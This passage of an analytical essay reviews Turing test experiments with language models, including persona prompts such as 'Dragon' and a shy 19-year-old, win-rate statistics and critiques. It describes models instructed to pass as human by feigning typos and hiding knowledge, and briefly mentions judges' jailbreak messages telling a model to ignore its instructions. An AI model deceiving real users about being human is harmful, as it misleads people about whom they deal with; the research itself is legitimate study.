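Kapor and Kurzweil had an early chance to settle the bet in 2014, when the University of Reading announced that Eugene Goostman had passed. People around the world congratulated Kurzweil on winning, but he turned the victory down in *My view on the chatbot claiming to pass the Turing test* (2014). He had chatted with the program and found that it lost track of the conversation and repeated itself word for word. Like Shanahan, he objected to the five-minute limit and to the persona, which he considered effectively a restriction on the test. He had predicted in an earlier book that people would announce passes too soon and that knowledgeable observers, probably including himself, would debunk them. Kapor agreed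 about Goostman. When the Long Now Foundation asked on Twitter whether the test had been rigorous enough to settle the bet, he answered "Not at all", according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), an item on Kurzweil's website. Kapor seems to have made no public statement about the bet's outcome since.

Kurzweil's objection to the persona is hard to reconcile with his own rules, which let every candidate respond with a fictional history and don't exclude a fictional childhood in Ukraine. The length of the interviews would have stopped Goostman. A program that forgets what the judge typed a minute earlier might go undetected for five minutes, but hardly for two hours with each of three judges.

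By 2024 machines were much better, but Kurzweil still did not claim the money. In an interview published as Bessemer's *AI escape velocity*, he repeated his date of 2029 but said it now looked pessimistic, since some people thought a machine had already passed. He said a pass would not be real until most people agreed on it, and he expected that agreement to begin forming in 2025. The blogger Wink, summarising Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Nearer*, describes the bet as a forecast that a machine would pass a more rigorous test than the one chatbots had already passed.

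General agreement is a different standard from the one in the wager. People could agree without a session, and a computer could pass a session while most people remained unconvinced. Forecasters have followed the formal terms. *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (Barnett, 2020) is a question about this bet on the forecasting site Metaculus, and it stays open until 31 December 2029.

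## What happened when people chatted with one partner and had to say whether it was human?

Nobody appears to have held the two-hour interviews that Kapor and Kurzweil agreed on, but since 2023 researchers have run much shorter tests on large language models, starting with the two-party format. By 2024, judges were mistaking OpenAI's GPT-4 for a human about half the time. However, they recognised real people as human only about two-thirds of the time, which makes the result harder to interpret than it looks.

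### A public game with ten million chats

In 2023 the Israeli company AI21 Labs released an online game in which players chatted with a stranger for two minutes and guessed whether it was a person or a bot. *Human or Not?* (Jannai, Meron and colleagues, 2023) reports that more than 1.5 million people played it in the first month and had over 10 million conversations. Players had 20 seconds to write each message of up to 100 characters and had to wait for a reply before sending another, so each side usually sent only four or five.

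The bots ran on several language models, including GPT-4 and AI21's Jurassic-2. Each had a persona prompt, written instructions telling the model what kind of person to play. One bot was Maria, a 42-year-old production worker from Rio de Janeiro who was witty, spelled badly and refused to answer factual questions. Another claimed to come from the future. AI21 gave some bots local news and weather reports, slowed their replies to human typing speed, and programmed some to leave the chat if the other player offended them.

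Players guessed correctly in 68% of games. They were right 73% of the time when their partner was a person and 60% of the time when it was a bot, mistaking the bot for a person in the other 40%. Jannai and colleagues compared the 68% with Turing's forecast that an average judge would have at most a 70% chance of being right. But the 68% includes games between two people, so the 60% is the better measure of how the bots did. Both figures are below 70%, but Turing's forecast allowed five minutes of questioning, longer than these games lasted.

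With millions of guesses, luck hardly affects these percentages. But AI21 had little control over what the players did. Nobody told them to act human, and many amused themselves by pretending to be bots. Variants of "As an AI language model" were among the most common phrases players typed. Partners still correctly judged that 75% of the players who used such language were human, slightly more than the average. Players fooled their partners more often by copying out replies from earlier chats with real bots.

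The pretence also helped the bots. When a bot typed nonsense, players often concluded that it was a person impersonating a bot. Even bots that used the stock phrases of AI models passed for human about a third of the time. Those phrases would have given them away if all the people had been trying to seem human.

The 60% is therefore a poor measure of how well a machine imitates someone who wants to be recognised as human. It is also an average over many bots and several models, not the score of any one of them.

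The game is more useful as a record of what people associate with machines. Partners recognised rude or vulgar players as human 87% of the time and very polite ones 69% of the time. Players spotted vulgar bots in only 52% of games. They spotted bots in only 55% of chats where somebody commented on spelling, presumably because they took a mistake as a sign of a human. When the conversation turned to geopolitical conflicts, they identified 68% of bots. Players chose their own tactics, so these are only correlations, but they suggest that rudeness and spelling mistakes make a bot more convincing.

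### Forty-five versions of a chatbot

In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, Jones and Bergen (2023) criticised AI21's game because its chats were short and each player had to prove they were human while judging whether the other was. It also lacked a weak program to show whether players were paying attention. On Jones and Bergen's own public website, one player asked the questions and the other only answered. Games lasted up to five minutes, and the machines included ELIZA as the weak program.

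Jones and Bergen built 45 AI players by combining GPT-4 or its predecessor GPT-3.5 with various persona prompts and temperature settings, which control how randomly a model chooses its words. Volunteers recruited through social media played 6,845 games. They discarded 2,104 games in which the judge had met only machines in the previous three games, because such judges had come to expect a machine, and another 11 in which the judge knew the other person. That left 4,730 games, 793 of them with a human partner.

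GPT-4's results depended heavily on the prompt. Judges took it for a human in 6% of games with the worst prompt and in 49.7% with the best, code-named Dragon. They took real people for human in 66% of games. The Dragon prompt describes someone young and "kind of sassy" who types in lower case, misspells words, swears now and then and never writes a full sentence when a word or two will do. This person is bad at maths, doesn't know much and isn't really trying to convince anybody.

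Small changes to this prompt had large effects. When Jones and Bergen asked for fewer spelling mistakes, the score fell to 35%, and when they lowered the temperature a little, it fell to 30%. Dragon was itself a light edit of a prompt that had scored 39%. One of AI21's published prompts scored only 21% with GPT-4, about half the bots' average in AI21's own game. A better prompt might therefore raise a low score in a Turing test.

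ELIZA scored 22%, slightly more than GPT-3.5 did with any prompt. It wasn't wordy or eager to help, which people expect a modern chatbot to be, and some judges thought it was too bad to be a current AI.

Jones and Bergen called their results ambiguous. The website's software gave more games to the versions that were doing well, so Dragon played 855 games and the worst prompt played 18. The best of 45 candidates will usually have had some luck, although luck has little effect over 855 games. The volunteers were a bigger problem, because nobody paid them to take the game seriously and some of the people being judged pretended to be machines, which lowered the score for humans.

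### The preregistered experiment

Jones and Bergen registered the hypotheses and planned analysis for their next study, *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), before collecting any data. They recruited about 500 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. About 100 acted as the human partners and were told to persuade the judge that they were human. The other 402 were judges, who each played one five-minute game with a partner chosen at random: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, ELIZA or a person.

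Both language models used a version of the Dragon prompt, with recent news added and a new American name and city for each game. The software delayed each reply by about 0.3 seconds per character, plus some time for reading and thinking, so a 30-character reply took about ten seconds or more.

Judges said their partner was human in 54% of games with GPT-4, 50% with GPT-3.5, 22% with ELIZA and 67% with real people. GPT-4 met the standard Jones and Bergen had set in advance, which was that its score should not differ significantly from 50% while ELIZA's was significantly lower. The judges who called GPT-4 human reported an average confidence of 73%, so they did not think they were guessing.

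With only 100 games, though, GPT-4's true rate could plausibly be from 44% to 63%. ELIZA's low score shows that the judges could spot a very weak program, but an experiment this small could easily miss a slight ability to spot a good one. It also found no clear difference between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, although Jones and Bergen had predicted that GPT-4 would do better. In 2023, GPT-3.5 had scored just 14% in 28 games with the Dragon prompt. The 2024 experiment used a newer version of the model and a different group of judges, but it isn't clear that either change explains the rise to 50%.

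Small talk was the judges' most common approach. Jones and Bergen classified 36% of judges as asking about personal details or daily life, and 13% as testing knowledge or reasoning. When judges explained their verdicts, 43% of the reasons concerned style, such as spelling, grammar and tone. Another 24% concerned personality, humour and the like, and only 10% concerned knowledge or reasoning. One judge was certain that GPT-4 was human because it had taken a while to google Addis Ababa, while another was certain that a real person was a machine, partly because the replies were slow.

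Judges who asked about logic or maths were right 78% of the time, and those who asked about human experiences were right 75% of the time, compared with about 60% for all judges. The 75% figure gives some support to Kapor, who expected a determined judge to expose a machine by asking about experiences. But the judges who chose these questions may have been better at the game anyway, and the figures include games against ELIZA, which was easy to recognise as a machine. Knowing more about language models did not help, although it had in 2023.

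The published version of the paper, by Jones, Rathi and colleagues (2025), adds a replication with GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model. Judges took GPT-4o with the same prompt for human in 77% of games, and real people in 71%. The judges and their human chat partners were 111 undergraduates who received course credit and played 616 games, according to Rathi, Bergen and Jones in *Judging the Judges* (2025). No student met the same AI player twice, so GPT-4o can have played at most 111 games with this prompt, and its six-point lead could easily be luck. Still, GPT-4o had at least matched real people in a two-party test, which Jones and Bergen had described in 2023 as a stricter standard than being judged human 50% of the time.

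### What a score of 54% means

A two-party score depends partly on how human the partner seems and partly on how willing the judges are to say "human". If the judges in the 2024 experiment had been more suspicious, and had said "human" 13 percentage points less often for every type of partner, GPT-4 would have scored 41% and real people 54%. GPT-4 might then have failed, although the judges would have been no better at telling the two apart. The judges could easily have had different expectations, because the instructions said only that they would meet a human or an AI, not that three-quarters of them would meet a machine.

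Comparing the machine's score with real people's score removes most of this effect. The last column of the table gives the average of the judges' accuracy with people and their accuracy with the machine, which is how often they would be right if half their partners were people and half were the machine. A figure of 50% would mean that they could not tell the difference.

| Test | Machine | Machine's score | Real people's score | Accuracy with an even mix |
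|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI21's game, 2023 | All bots | 40% | 73% | 66.5% |
| Public website, 2023 | GPT-4, best prompt | 50% | 66% | 58% |
| Preregistered, 2024 | ELIZA | 22% | 67% | 72.5% |
| Preregistered, 2024 | GPT-3.5 | 50% | 67% | 58.5% |
| Preregistered, 2024 | GPT-4 | 54% | 67% | 56.5% |
| Student replication | GPT-4o | 77% | 71% | 47% |

On this measure, the 2024 judges had a slight ability to tell GPT-4 from a person. That ability was probably real, because a gap as large as the one between 54% and 67% would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. The paper's title, *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, is therefore too strong for its main experiment. In the 2024 version, Jones and colleagues called the result the first robust demonstration of a machine passing an interactive two-player test. In the published version, they added "On some interpretations"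 before that claim.

A rough calculation shows what might have happened if the judges had met GPT-4 and a person together. Psychologists often model such decisions by assuming that each partner leaves an impression of humanness that varies from game to game along a bell curve. In a two-party test, the judge says "human" if the impression is strong enough. Scores of 67% and 54% put the average person 0.44 standard deviations above the judges' threshold and the average GPT-4 chat 0.10 above it, a difference of 0.34. If a judge meets both and picks the one who leaves the stronger impression, the person wins with probability

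Φ(0.34 / √2) ≈ 0.60

where Φ is the share of a bell curve that lies below a given point. GPT-4's win rate would be about 40%, enough for Warwick and Shah's 30% standard but not for the chance standard. The model ignores the possibility that judges ask different questions when they have two partners to compare, so it is no substitute for a real three-party test such as the one in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025).

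### Why real people fall short of 100%

Judges mistook real people for machines about a third of the time. Jones and Bergen attribute this to judges' rising expectations of machines. When programs are poor, judges can assume that anyone who makes sense is a person. Once a machine can make sense too, they have to doubt everyone, and they take some real people for machines. If a machine imitated people perfectly, people could score close to 100% only if judges called nearly everyone human, which would give the machine a score close to 100% too.

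Better machines can't be the whole explanation, because the audience in Guwahati rated real people no higher in 2011, when the machine was only Cleverbot. Jones and Bergen also suggest that judges strongly dislike being deceived and so lean towards answering "machine", which is the danger Turing described in 1952. A few minutes of small talk also gives judges little evidence. In the student games, one judge was completely sure that a real person was an AI, partly because the judge thought nobody would bring chips and guacamole to a Thanksgiving party with friends.

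Jones and Bergen argued in 2023 that comparing a machine with real people may be unfair to the machine, because it has to deceive the judge while the people only have to be honest. That is a reason to be impressed when a machine matches people's scores, but it doesn't make 50% a better standard for a two-party test, because what counts as a good score depends on how suspicious the judges are.

### Reading the conversation afterwards

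A live judge can follow up on a weak answer, as in the oral examination that Turing mentioned. To find out how much this matters, researchers gave finished transcripts to people who had taken no part in the conversations, and also to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In Rathi (2025), *GPT-4 is Judged More Human than Humans*, all three kinds of reader did worse than the live judges. The human readers were right about 49% of the time, compared with about 65% for the live judges. All three kinds of reader also judged the best GPT-4 player to be human more often than they judged real people to be.

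But the gap may have arisen because the readers and the live judges came from different populations. Rathi, Bergen and Jones repeated the comparison with students in both roles. Fifty readers each judged 50 transcripts from the GPT-4o games and got 60% right. The live judges, who could ask their own questions, did only slightly better at 64%, and the difference could be due to chance.

The judges may not have known what to ask, or the machine may have been good enough to withstand questioning. The 2024 experiment favours the first explanation, since small talk was the most common approach and the few judges who asked about logic or maths did better. The finding also weakens one objection to Colby's results with PARRY, that his psychiatrists could only read transcripts, because readers may lose little if the person asking the questions isn't asking good ones.

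The readers took GPT-4o with the Dragon prompt for a human 84% of the time, compared with 73% for real people, a gap too large to be due to chance. They still identified ELIZA as a machine 88% of the time. GPT-4o scored only 30% when its prompt contained little more than an instruction to persuade the judge that it was human, so the Dragon persona raised its score by 54 points.

GPT-4o judged the same transcripts correctly only 49% of the time, mainly because it labelled 81% of them human. When the chat partner was GPT-4o itself using the Dragon prompt, it answered "human" in 95% of cases.

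## What did the strictest positive study find?

GPT-4's scores in two-party tests implied that it would win only about 40% of games if judges met it alongside a real person. Jones and Bergen then ran three-party tests on newer models. Judges picked the best of these, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, over the real person in 73% of games when it was told to play a shy 19-year-old. Jones and Bergen released these results as a preprint in March 2025, and the journal PNAS published them in May 2026 with a further experiment that used longer games.

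### How the games worked

Jones and Bergen ran the same experiment on two groups. One was 126 psychology undergraduates at UC San Diego, who took part for course credit and were about 21 on average. The other was 158 people paid through Prolific, with an average age of 39. Within each group, everyone played eight rounds, four as a judge and four as the human foil, so the foil always came from the judge's own group. Participants weren't told after a round whether the verdict was right, so the judges had little chance to improve with practice.

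The judge had a split screen with two chats, one with the foil and one with a machine, and sent the first message in each. Messages could be up to 300 characters long, neither player could see the other's chat, and software delayed the machine's replies by an amount that depended on the length of the messages. After five minutes, or sooner if the judge was ready, the judge had to say which player was human, how confident they were and why. Jones and Bergen analysed 1,023 games. A typical conversation had eight messages, so the judge wrote about four to each player.

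The two main models were GPT-4.5 and LLaMa-3.1-405B, a large model that Meta lets anyone download. Each played under two prompts. The minimal prompt told the model that it was about to take part in a Turing test and had to convince the judge that it was human. The persona prompt, which *The Transformer Revolution, Part 1* (2026) reprints, also gave it a character to play, a 19-year-old who likes video games and internet culture, is a bit nerdy and introverted, and doesn't try very hard to convince anyone. Both prompts included facts that a real participant would know, such as the rules of the game, recent news, and either the Prolific payment or the psychology department's current courses.

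Jones and Bergen chose this persona and these two models after trying five prompts and seven models in a preliminary study. They then tested their choices in new games, so the luck that usually helps the best of many candidates could not carry over into the published scores.

For comparison, the study also included ELIZA and the older GPT-4o, which played only with the minimal prompt. Each judge faced GPT-4.5 and LLaMa once each with the persona, one of those two models again with the minimal prompt, and either GPT-4o or ELIZA.

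### The win rates

| Machine | Students | Prolific workers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa, persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa, minimal prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, minimal prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, minimal prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% |

The overall figures are those Jones and Bergen report. Win rates calculated from their published wins and losses are 35% for GPT-4.5 with the minimal prompt and 22% for GPT-4o, but using these instead would not change the argument.

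With the persona, both models reached the 50% mark overall. With the minimal prompt, they would still have passed under Warwick and Shah's 30% rule, but only because of the Prolific workers. Nobody can apply Copeland's standard to these results, because Jones and Bergen ran no games in which a man imitated a woman.

The students were better than the Prolific workers at spotting every machine. For LLaMa with the persona, the gap was 19 points, which would arise by chance only about once in 400 experiments. Its overall score of 56% averages two different results, so it describes neither group well.

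Jones and Bergen suggest that the students had more in common with the people they were questioning. A student can ask another student about the latest slang or where to have lunch on campus, and a prompt that lists the department's courses won't cover all of that. The students also asked more questions about logic and maths, while the Prolific workers asked more about emotions and more often tried to get the players to write something taboo. But the students did better than the workers with all but one of the approaches that both groups used, so their choice of questions explains little of the gap. Even the students picked GPT-4.5 over the real student as the human in more than two-thirds of its games.

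### When is a machine indistinguishable from a person?

As in 2024, Jones and Bergen required the machine's win rate not to be significantly below 50%, and ELIZA's to be significantly below it. They acknowledge that a machine can satisfy this rule either because judges cannot tell it from a person or because there were too few games to show that they can.

Whether a model passes can depend on how many games it plays. GPT-4.5 with the minimal prompt won 32 of its 76 games with Prolific judges, or 42%. That is not significantly below half (P = 0.09), so on those games alone it would have passed. If it had won 42% of four times as many games, P would have been about 0.003 and it would have failed. Jones and Bergen did not count it as a robust pass, because the student judges clearly did better than chance against it.

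LLaMa's result with the students, even with the persona, is open to the same doubt. It won 49 of 108 games, or 45.4%. The usual formula for a 95% confidence interval gives

45.4% ± 1.96 × √(0.454 × 0.546 / 108) ≈ 45.4% ± 9.4%

or roughly 36% to 55%. A true win rate of 50%, at which the judges would be guessing, is inside this range. So is 40%, at which they would pick the right player three times in five. Jones and Bergen give P = 0.08 for this comparison, although the z-score they print beside it, −0.96, corresponds to about 0.17. Neither value is significant, but an experiment of this size was never likely to catch a small difference. If students could pick out the human 55% of the time, 108 games would reveal it only about one time in four.

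To show that judges cannot tell the difference, an experimenter has to say beforehand what difference would be too small to matter, and then run enough games to rule out a larger one. With a tolerance of five percentage points either side of 50%, that takes at least 384 games with one machine. LLaMa's 108 games with the students support only the weaker conclusion that any advantage the students had was probably modest.

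GPT-4.5 doesn't have this problem. It won 111 of 147 games with Prolific judges, which gives an interval of 69% to 82%, and 74 of 107 games with students, which gives 60% to 78%. Both intervals lie entirely above 50%, so the result doesn't depend on the absence of a detectable difference. In their 2023 paper, Jones and Bergen had described requiring a machine to beat chance, rather than merely match it, as the more conservative solution. None of the 45 AI players they tested for that paper met this standard.

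Judges who don't read the answers would also give any machine a score of about 50%. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* criticises the study on this point. It cites ELIZA's score and notes that Jones and Bergen didn't quiz participants on the instructions or pay a bonus for correct verdicts.

A rough calculation shows that careless judging can't explain GPT-4.5's success. In the worst case, every student who picked ELIZA as the human was guessing. Guessers pick the machine half the time, so ELIZA's 18% would mean that about 37% of verdicts were guesses. Without those guesses, LLaMa's score with the students would fall from 45% to 43%, and GPT-4.5's would rise from 69% to 80%, because guessing pulls every score towards 50%.

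Careless foils might explain some of it, however. A student who types a few bored replies for course credit is weak competition for a machine, and the study didn't reward foils for being recognised as human. The critics' proposal of a bonus for both the judge and the foil is a good one.

### Games of fifteen minutes

The five-minute limit was the obvious thing to criticize, so Jones and Bergen ran a third experiment with a fifteen-minute limit. They recruited 205 people through Prolific, who played 396 games and could not end them early. A typical conversation now had 22 messages instead of eight. OpenAI had deprecated GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 with the same persona prompt.

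ELIZA won 17% of its games. The next table compares the other results with those of the five-minute games, with 95% intervals calculated from the published counts.

| Machine, with persona | Judges and time limit | Wins | Win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Students, 5 minutes | 74 of 107 | 69% | 60% to 78% |
| GPT-4.5 | Prolific, 5 minutes | 111 of 147 | 76% | 69% to 82% |
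| LLaMa | Students, 5 minutes | 49 of 108 | 45% | 36% to 55% |
| LLaMa | Prolific, 5 minutes | 90 of 139 | 65% | 57% to 73% |
| LLaMa | Prolific, 15 minutes | 84 of 151 | 56% | 48% to 64% |
| GPT-5 | Prolific, 15 minutes | 89 of 150 | 59% | 51% to 67% |

Both language models again passed by the rule Jones and Bergen had set. GPT-5 also beat chance, but after a statistical correction the result was right at the usual threshold for significance (P = 0.05).

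Jones and Bergen conclude that time pressure did not produce their original findings. That seems broadly right, but there are signs that the extra ten minutes helped the judges a little. LLaMa and ELIZA are the only machines that Prolific workers judged at both game lengths. In the longer games, LLaMa's win rate was 9 points lower and ELIZA's was 11 points lower. Either drop alone could easily be luck, but chance would produce an average change that large only about 2% of the time. However, the two experiments used different people at different times, so something other than the extra time may have caused the drops.

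The five-minute games don't show clearly how time affected accuracy, because judges could stop whenever they liked. Judges who spent longer on a game were right more often about LLaMa but less often about ELIZA. The ELIZA result is probably because judges who saw through it at once ended the game, so the long games were those in which the judge was already unsure. In the fifteen-minute experiment, where every game ran to the end, the number of messages made no difference to accuracy.

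GPT-4.5 has no score for the fifteen-minute games, so the study's most striking result, that judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human more often than they picked the real person, comes only from the short games. Jones and Bergen acknowledge that tests of an hour or more might be harder for all these models.

### What the judges asked

Jones and Bergen sorted the judges' approaches into types, and some games counted under several. In 61% of games the judge made small talk, such as asking what the players had done that day or what their job was. In 50% the judge asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences. Judges asked outright whether a player was human in 19% of games, and in 13% they tested whether the players knew about their surroundings, such as the weather or the layout of the screen. Only 12% of games included questions about knowledge and reasoning, the category that covers Turing's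 sums and chess problems.

Rapaport, following Dennett, distinguishes "friendly conversation" from "aggressive probing", and most of these games clearly belong to the first kind. The most successful judges typed nonsense or hit random keys, as Weintraub had once recommended, or tried a "jailbreak", a message meant to override the model's instructions, for example by telling it to ignore everything it had been told before. Few judges tried these methods, and Jones and Bergen can't say whether the methods themselves worked or whether skilful judges happened to choose them.

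Questions about the weather and about human experiences were among the least successful at exposing the machine. This counts against Kapor's view that questions about experience would do so, and it conflicts with the two-party result of 2024, which had seemed to support him. Jones and Bergen argue that a model has read so much about being in love or feeling the wind on one's face that it can easily imitate the answers. Kapor could fairly answer that he had in mind much more determined questioning than a few friendly questions in five minutes.

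The judges' most common reasons for their verdicts, at 27%, concerned style, such as a typo or a turn of phrase. Another 23% concerned the flow of the conversation, such as one player repeatedly avoiding questions. Many judges could give no reason beyond a feeling.

Judges were most often right when they paid attention to how directly a player handled questions, or noticed that a player didn't know something. One judge chose a player as the human because the player had missed a fact "that any AI should know". A language model has to hide how much it knows about nearly every subject, much as Turing's imaginary machine had to hide its skill at arithmetic.

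No type of person was consistently better at the game. None of age, knowledge of language models or frequent use of chatbots predicted accuracy in both five-minute groups, and in the longer games no characteristic that Jones and Bergen recorded predicted it. Students who thought they were accurate tended to be, but this was not true of the Prolific workers. Jones and Bergen recruited no specialists, so an expert in AI or psychology might do better.

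### Why judges preferred the machine to real people

GPT-4.5's win rate of 73% looks too high for a test of imitation, because a perfect copy of a human player should win half the time. Reversing every verdict in GPT-4.5's games would have given the right answer in 73% of them. Strictly speaking, the judges' choices did distinguish the machine from the people, but the judges usually identified the machine as the human.

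*The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* treats a score above 50%, like this one, as a sign of a fault in the experiment. Commenting on GPT-4's 54% in the two-party test, it argues that a machine should never outperform humans at being human. This would be true if judges had an accurate idea of how people and machines write. The Loebner judge who took the Shakespeare expert for a computer showed that they don't, and better procedures would not automatically correct this.

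Jones and Bergen give much the same explanation for GPT-4.5. A judge can only compare each player with mental pictures of a person and an AI. Many people expect an AI to be polite and well informed and to spell correctly. A machine that breaks all these expectations can fit the picture of a person better than a real person does, particularly one who writes carefully. Jones and Bergen add that people also differ in how human they seem. If two humans played against each other, judges might well prefer one of them consistently, and nobody would conclude that the other was a machine. A machine can be more convincing than most people, just as it can write better poetry than most people.

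This is a good defence of the claim that GPT-4.5 passed. It fits less well with their word "indistinguishable", because judges could perceive some difference between GPT-4.5 and the foils, even though they misread it.

The foils may have contributed to this by trying to seem human. Kabbach (2025), in *Normality and the Turing Test*, points out that players in such a game behave as they think a normal person should, rather than as they normally would. That may be less convincing than not trying, and GPT-4.5 had instructions not to try very hard.

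The machine's lead may not last if it depends on mistaken expectations. A few rounds with feedback might teach judges that the sulky teenager is usually the machine, and Jones and Bergen propose giving judges this practice in future experiments. They also quote Brian Christian, who wrote a book about taking part in a Turing test contest as one of the humans being judged. He predicted that the contest to watch would be the one held the year after a machine first passed, when people would come back and try harder.

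### Did the persona prompt do the work?

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, objects in *AI has (sort of) passed the Turing Test* that the model needed coaching. He compares its persona, an introverted 19-year-old, to the Ukrainian schoolboy played by the chatbot Eugene Goostman, and writes that success was "still in no small part about the tricks". He adds that without the persona, ChatGPT lost to ELIZA.

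The persona prompt raised GPT-4.5's win rate from 36% to 73% and LLaMa's from 38% to 56%. Jones and Bergen assigned machines to games at random, so the prompt must have caused nearly all of the difference. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* reports the same pattern in a separate three-party test of a far smaller Llama model, which won 2 of 29 games without instructions to write like a person and 9 of 31 with them.

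ELIZA did outscore GPT-4o, as Marcus said, but only by two percentage points, which is too small a gap to mean anything in a sample of this size. GPT-4.5 with the minimal prompt scored 12 points more than ELIZA. That gap was not significant among the students or the Prolific workers separately, but with both groups combined, a gap that large would arise by chance only about 3% of the time. So GPT-4.5 with the minimal prompt probably did better than ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, though by less than their abilities would suggest.

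The prompt was not enough either. LLaMa received the same persona but won 17 percentage points less often than GPT-4.5, a difference much too large to be luck. In Popular Science's *ChatGPT passed the Turing Test. Now what?*, Jones says that very large models tend to have better social skills than small ones, even when the small ones do well at maths, and that GPT-4.5 was rumoured to be one of the largest. He also says it was hard to stop the models from sounding like ChatGPT. They needed to write in fragments and make occasional typing errors, but a model told to misspell would misspell every word, and its mistakes did not look like human typos.

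Jones and Bergen answer the objection by arguing that every machine needs instructions from somebody. Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA's rules, and a language model with no prompt would fail at once by revealing that it was an AI. They also argue that engineers could train the same behaviour into a model so that it needed no prompt, and that this would hardly change what the result means.

These two replies succeed, and Turing's wording supports them. He asked whether a computer could play the game well if it had "an appropriate programme", not whether it could work out how to play by itself. The player that passed in this study was a model together with about a paragraph of advice, which Turing's 1950 rules allow.

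Their third reply is weaker. They argue that in a three-party test the machine must seem more human than the actual person beside it, so superficial tricks may explain why a machine fails but cannot be enough for it to succeed. But a comparison can be just as superficial as a single judgment. Suppose both players answer every question sensibly, and the judge picks the one who makes a typo. The machine needs sensible answers to compete with a person, which rules out ELIZA, but the judge still decides based on the typo. Since style was the most common reason for a verdict, many games may have been decided this way.

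The comparison with Goostman is only partly fair. The 19-year-old is an adult who writes fluent English and, in the student games, was almost the same age as the foils, so this character excuses fewer mistakes than Goostman's did. But a shy person who isn't trying to convince anybody can give short answers and leave questions unanswered, which gives the judge less evidence. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) notes another advantage, that the character was fictional and the judges were strangers. No judge knew anything about this 19-year-old that an answer could contradict, so the study does not show that a model could pass for a particular person to someone who knows them.

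Kabbach had argued that models such as ChatGPT were unlikely to pass, because companies build them to be correct and exceptional, while the test rewards being ordinary. He accepted that engineers could train a model to make mistakes, but thought that finding the right mistakes and assembling the data to teach them would be a serious scientific challenge. The results with the minimal prompt fit his account. The results with the persona prompt suggest that the models had already learned ordinary human behaviour from their training text and only needed to be told to use it. Similarly, Bergen says in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models can appear human-like, but may be less able "to figure out what it would take to appear human-like".

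In this study people did the figuring out, by trying five prompts and keeping the best. The foils had no such help. Jones and Bergen concede that real people might have matched GPT-4.5 if they too had been told to play an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang. They did not test this, though it would be easy to do. If the coached foils did as well as GPT-4.5, the persona's style would explain the model's lead over real people, but the model would still have matched them. If judges instead picked the coached foils most of the time, Marcus would have a much better case.

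## Why do other experiments find that people still spot the machine?

In Jones and Bergen's PNAS study, judges picked GPT-4.5, playing a shy 19-year-old, over a real person in 73% of games. At the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo over a real person in one of 37 games. Both teams ran three-party tests with non-expert judges, but their models and instructions differed, which explains much of the gap. The New Zealand judges may also have been harder to fool.

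### Games with no time limit

Temtsin and colleagues followed Turing's 1950 paper as closely as they could. They recruited 210 people from the university and ran 42 games between a machine and a human, plus 42 in which a man imitated a woman. They dropped two games because of trouble with OpenAI's servers and eight because players had misunderstood their roles, which left 37 of each kind. Nobody played more than once. Because Turing had ruled out experts in 1952, they kept people from computer science and philosophy out of the machine games.

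After practising on a dummy chatbot, the judge sat in a separate room with two laptops, one for each hidden player. The judge had to wait for a player's reply before sending that player another message, but could continue the conversations for as long as they liked. To finish, the judge stuck a note reading "COMPUTER" on one laptop and one reading "HUMAN" on the other, then moved a chess piece into view of a camera to summon the experimenter.

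Judges were right in 36 of the 37 machine games, or 97%, with a 95% interval of 88% to 100%. (One sentence in the paper's results swaps the scores of the two kinds of game, but the abstract and the statistical analysis agree on which is which.) GPT-4-Turbo failed by every proposed standard, including Warwick and Shah's 30% threshold.

Temtsin and colleagues used GPT-4-Turbo, which OpenAI released in November 2023, because it was cheaper than GPT-4. They told it to play a Canterbury student with a unisex name and to invent the rest of its personality. They also asked it to make frequent grammatical errors but use "formal language for up to two sentences", and to ask few questions of its own. The resulting character is odd, and nearly the opposite of the slangy teenager in Jones and Bergen's study. The model was also told to pause before answering, as if typing, which a language model cannot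 do by itself. Unless the software added a delay, the speed of the replies may have revealed the machine.

Temtsin and colleagues suggest that their result may hold for other language models, because progress has become incremental, and that such a test may not be worth repeating for several more model generations. Jones and Bergen's results make this unlikely, since GPT-4o won 21% of its games and the newer GPT-4.5 won 36% with the same minimal prompt.

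### The man-woman benchmark, measured

The other 37 games measured how often men succeed in passing for women, which the debate about pass marks had lacked. Judges identified the man and the woman correctly in 16 games (43%), so the men misled them in 21 (57%). By the standard that Temtsin and colleagues take from Copeland, GPT-4-Turbo needed to mislead judges about that often, but it misled them 3% of the time.

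Because the men did so well, this standard turned out to be slightly stricter than the chance standard. But with only 37 games, the men's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 41% to 72%. Temtsin and colleagues acknowledge that their data give no statistical reason to prefer the man-woman benchmark to 50%. They still recommend it because it is closer to what Turing wrote, though they admit it takes considerable effort.

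If men usually succeed about half the time, the two standards will nearly always agree and experimenters would not need to apply both. A study of one university's volunteers cannot establish that men do. GPT-4.5's 73% would be well above a 57% standard, while the 59% that GPT-5 scored in Jones and Bergen's fifteen-minute games and LLaMa's 56% in the same experiment would be too close to it to judge. This comparison is rough because the judges were different people in a different country.

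### Other games that the machine lost

Judges also usually spotted the machine in an earlier and much smaller experiment. Ten judges each spent seven minutes with ChatGPT-4 and a real person, and nine chose correctly. They said they recognised the machine because its answers were more intelligent than the human's. If the judges had been guessing, exactly nine out of ten would have been right 0.98% of the time. Temtsin and colleagues mistakenly describe that figure as the probability of ChatGPT-4 passing the test. They rightly complain that the published account leaves out important details, such as whether the judges talked to both players at once. Giunti (2025), in *ChatGPT-4 in the Turing Test*, argues that so little data cannot justify the conclusion that ChatGPT-4 fails. One win in ten is compatible with a true win rate of anything up to about 45%, so the experiment suggests that this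 version of ChatGPT-4 fell short of 50% but gives little indication of how far.

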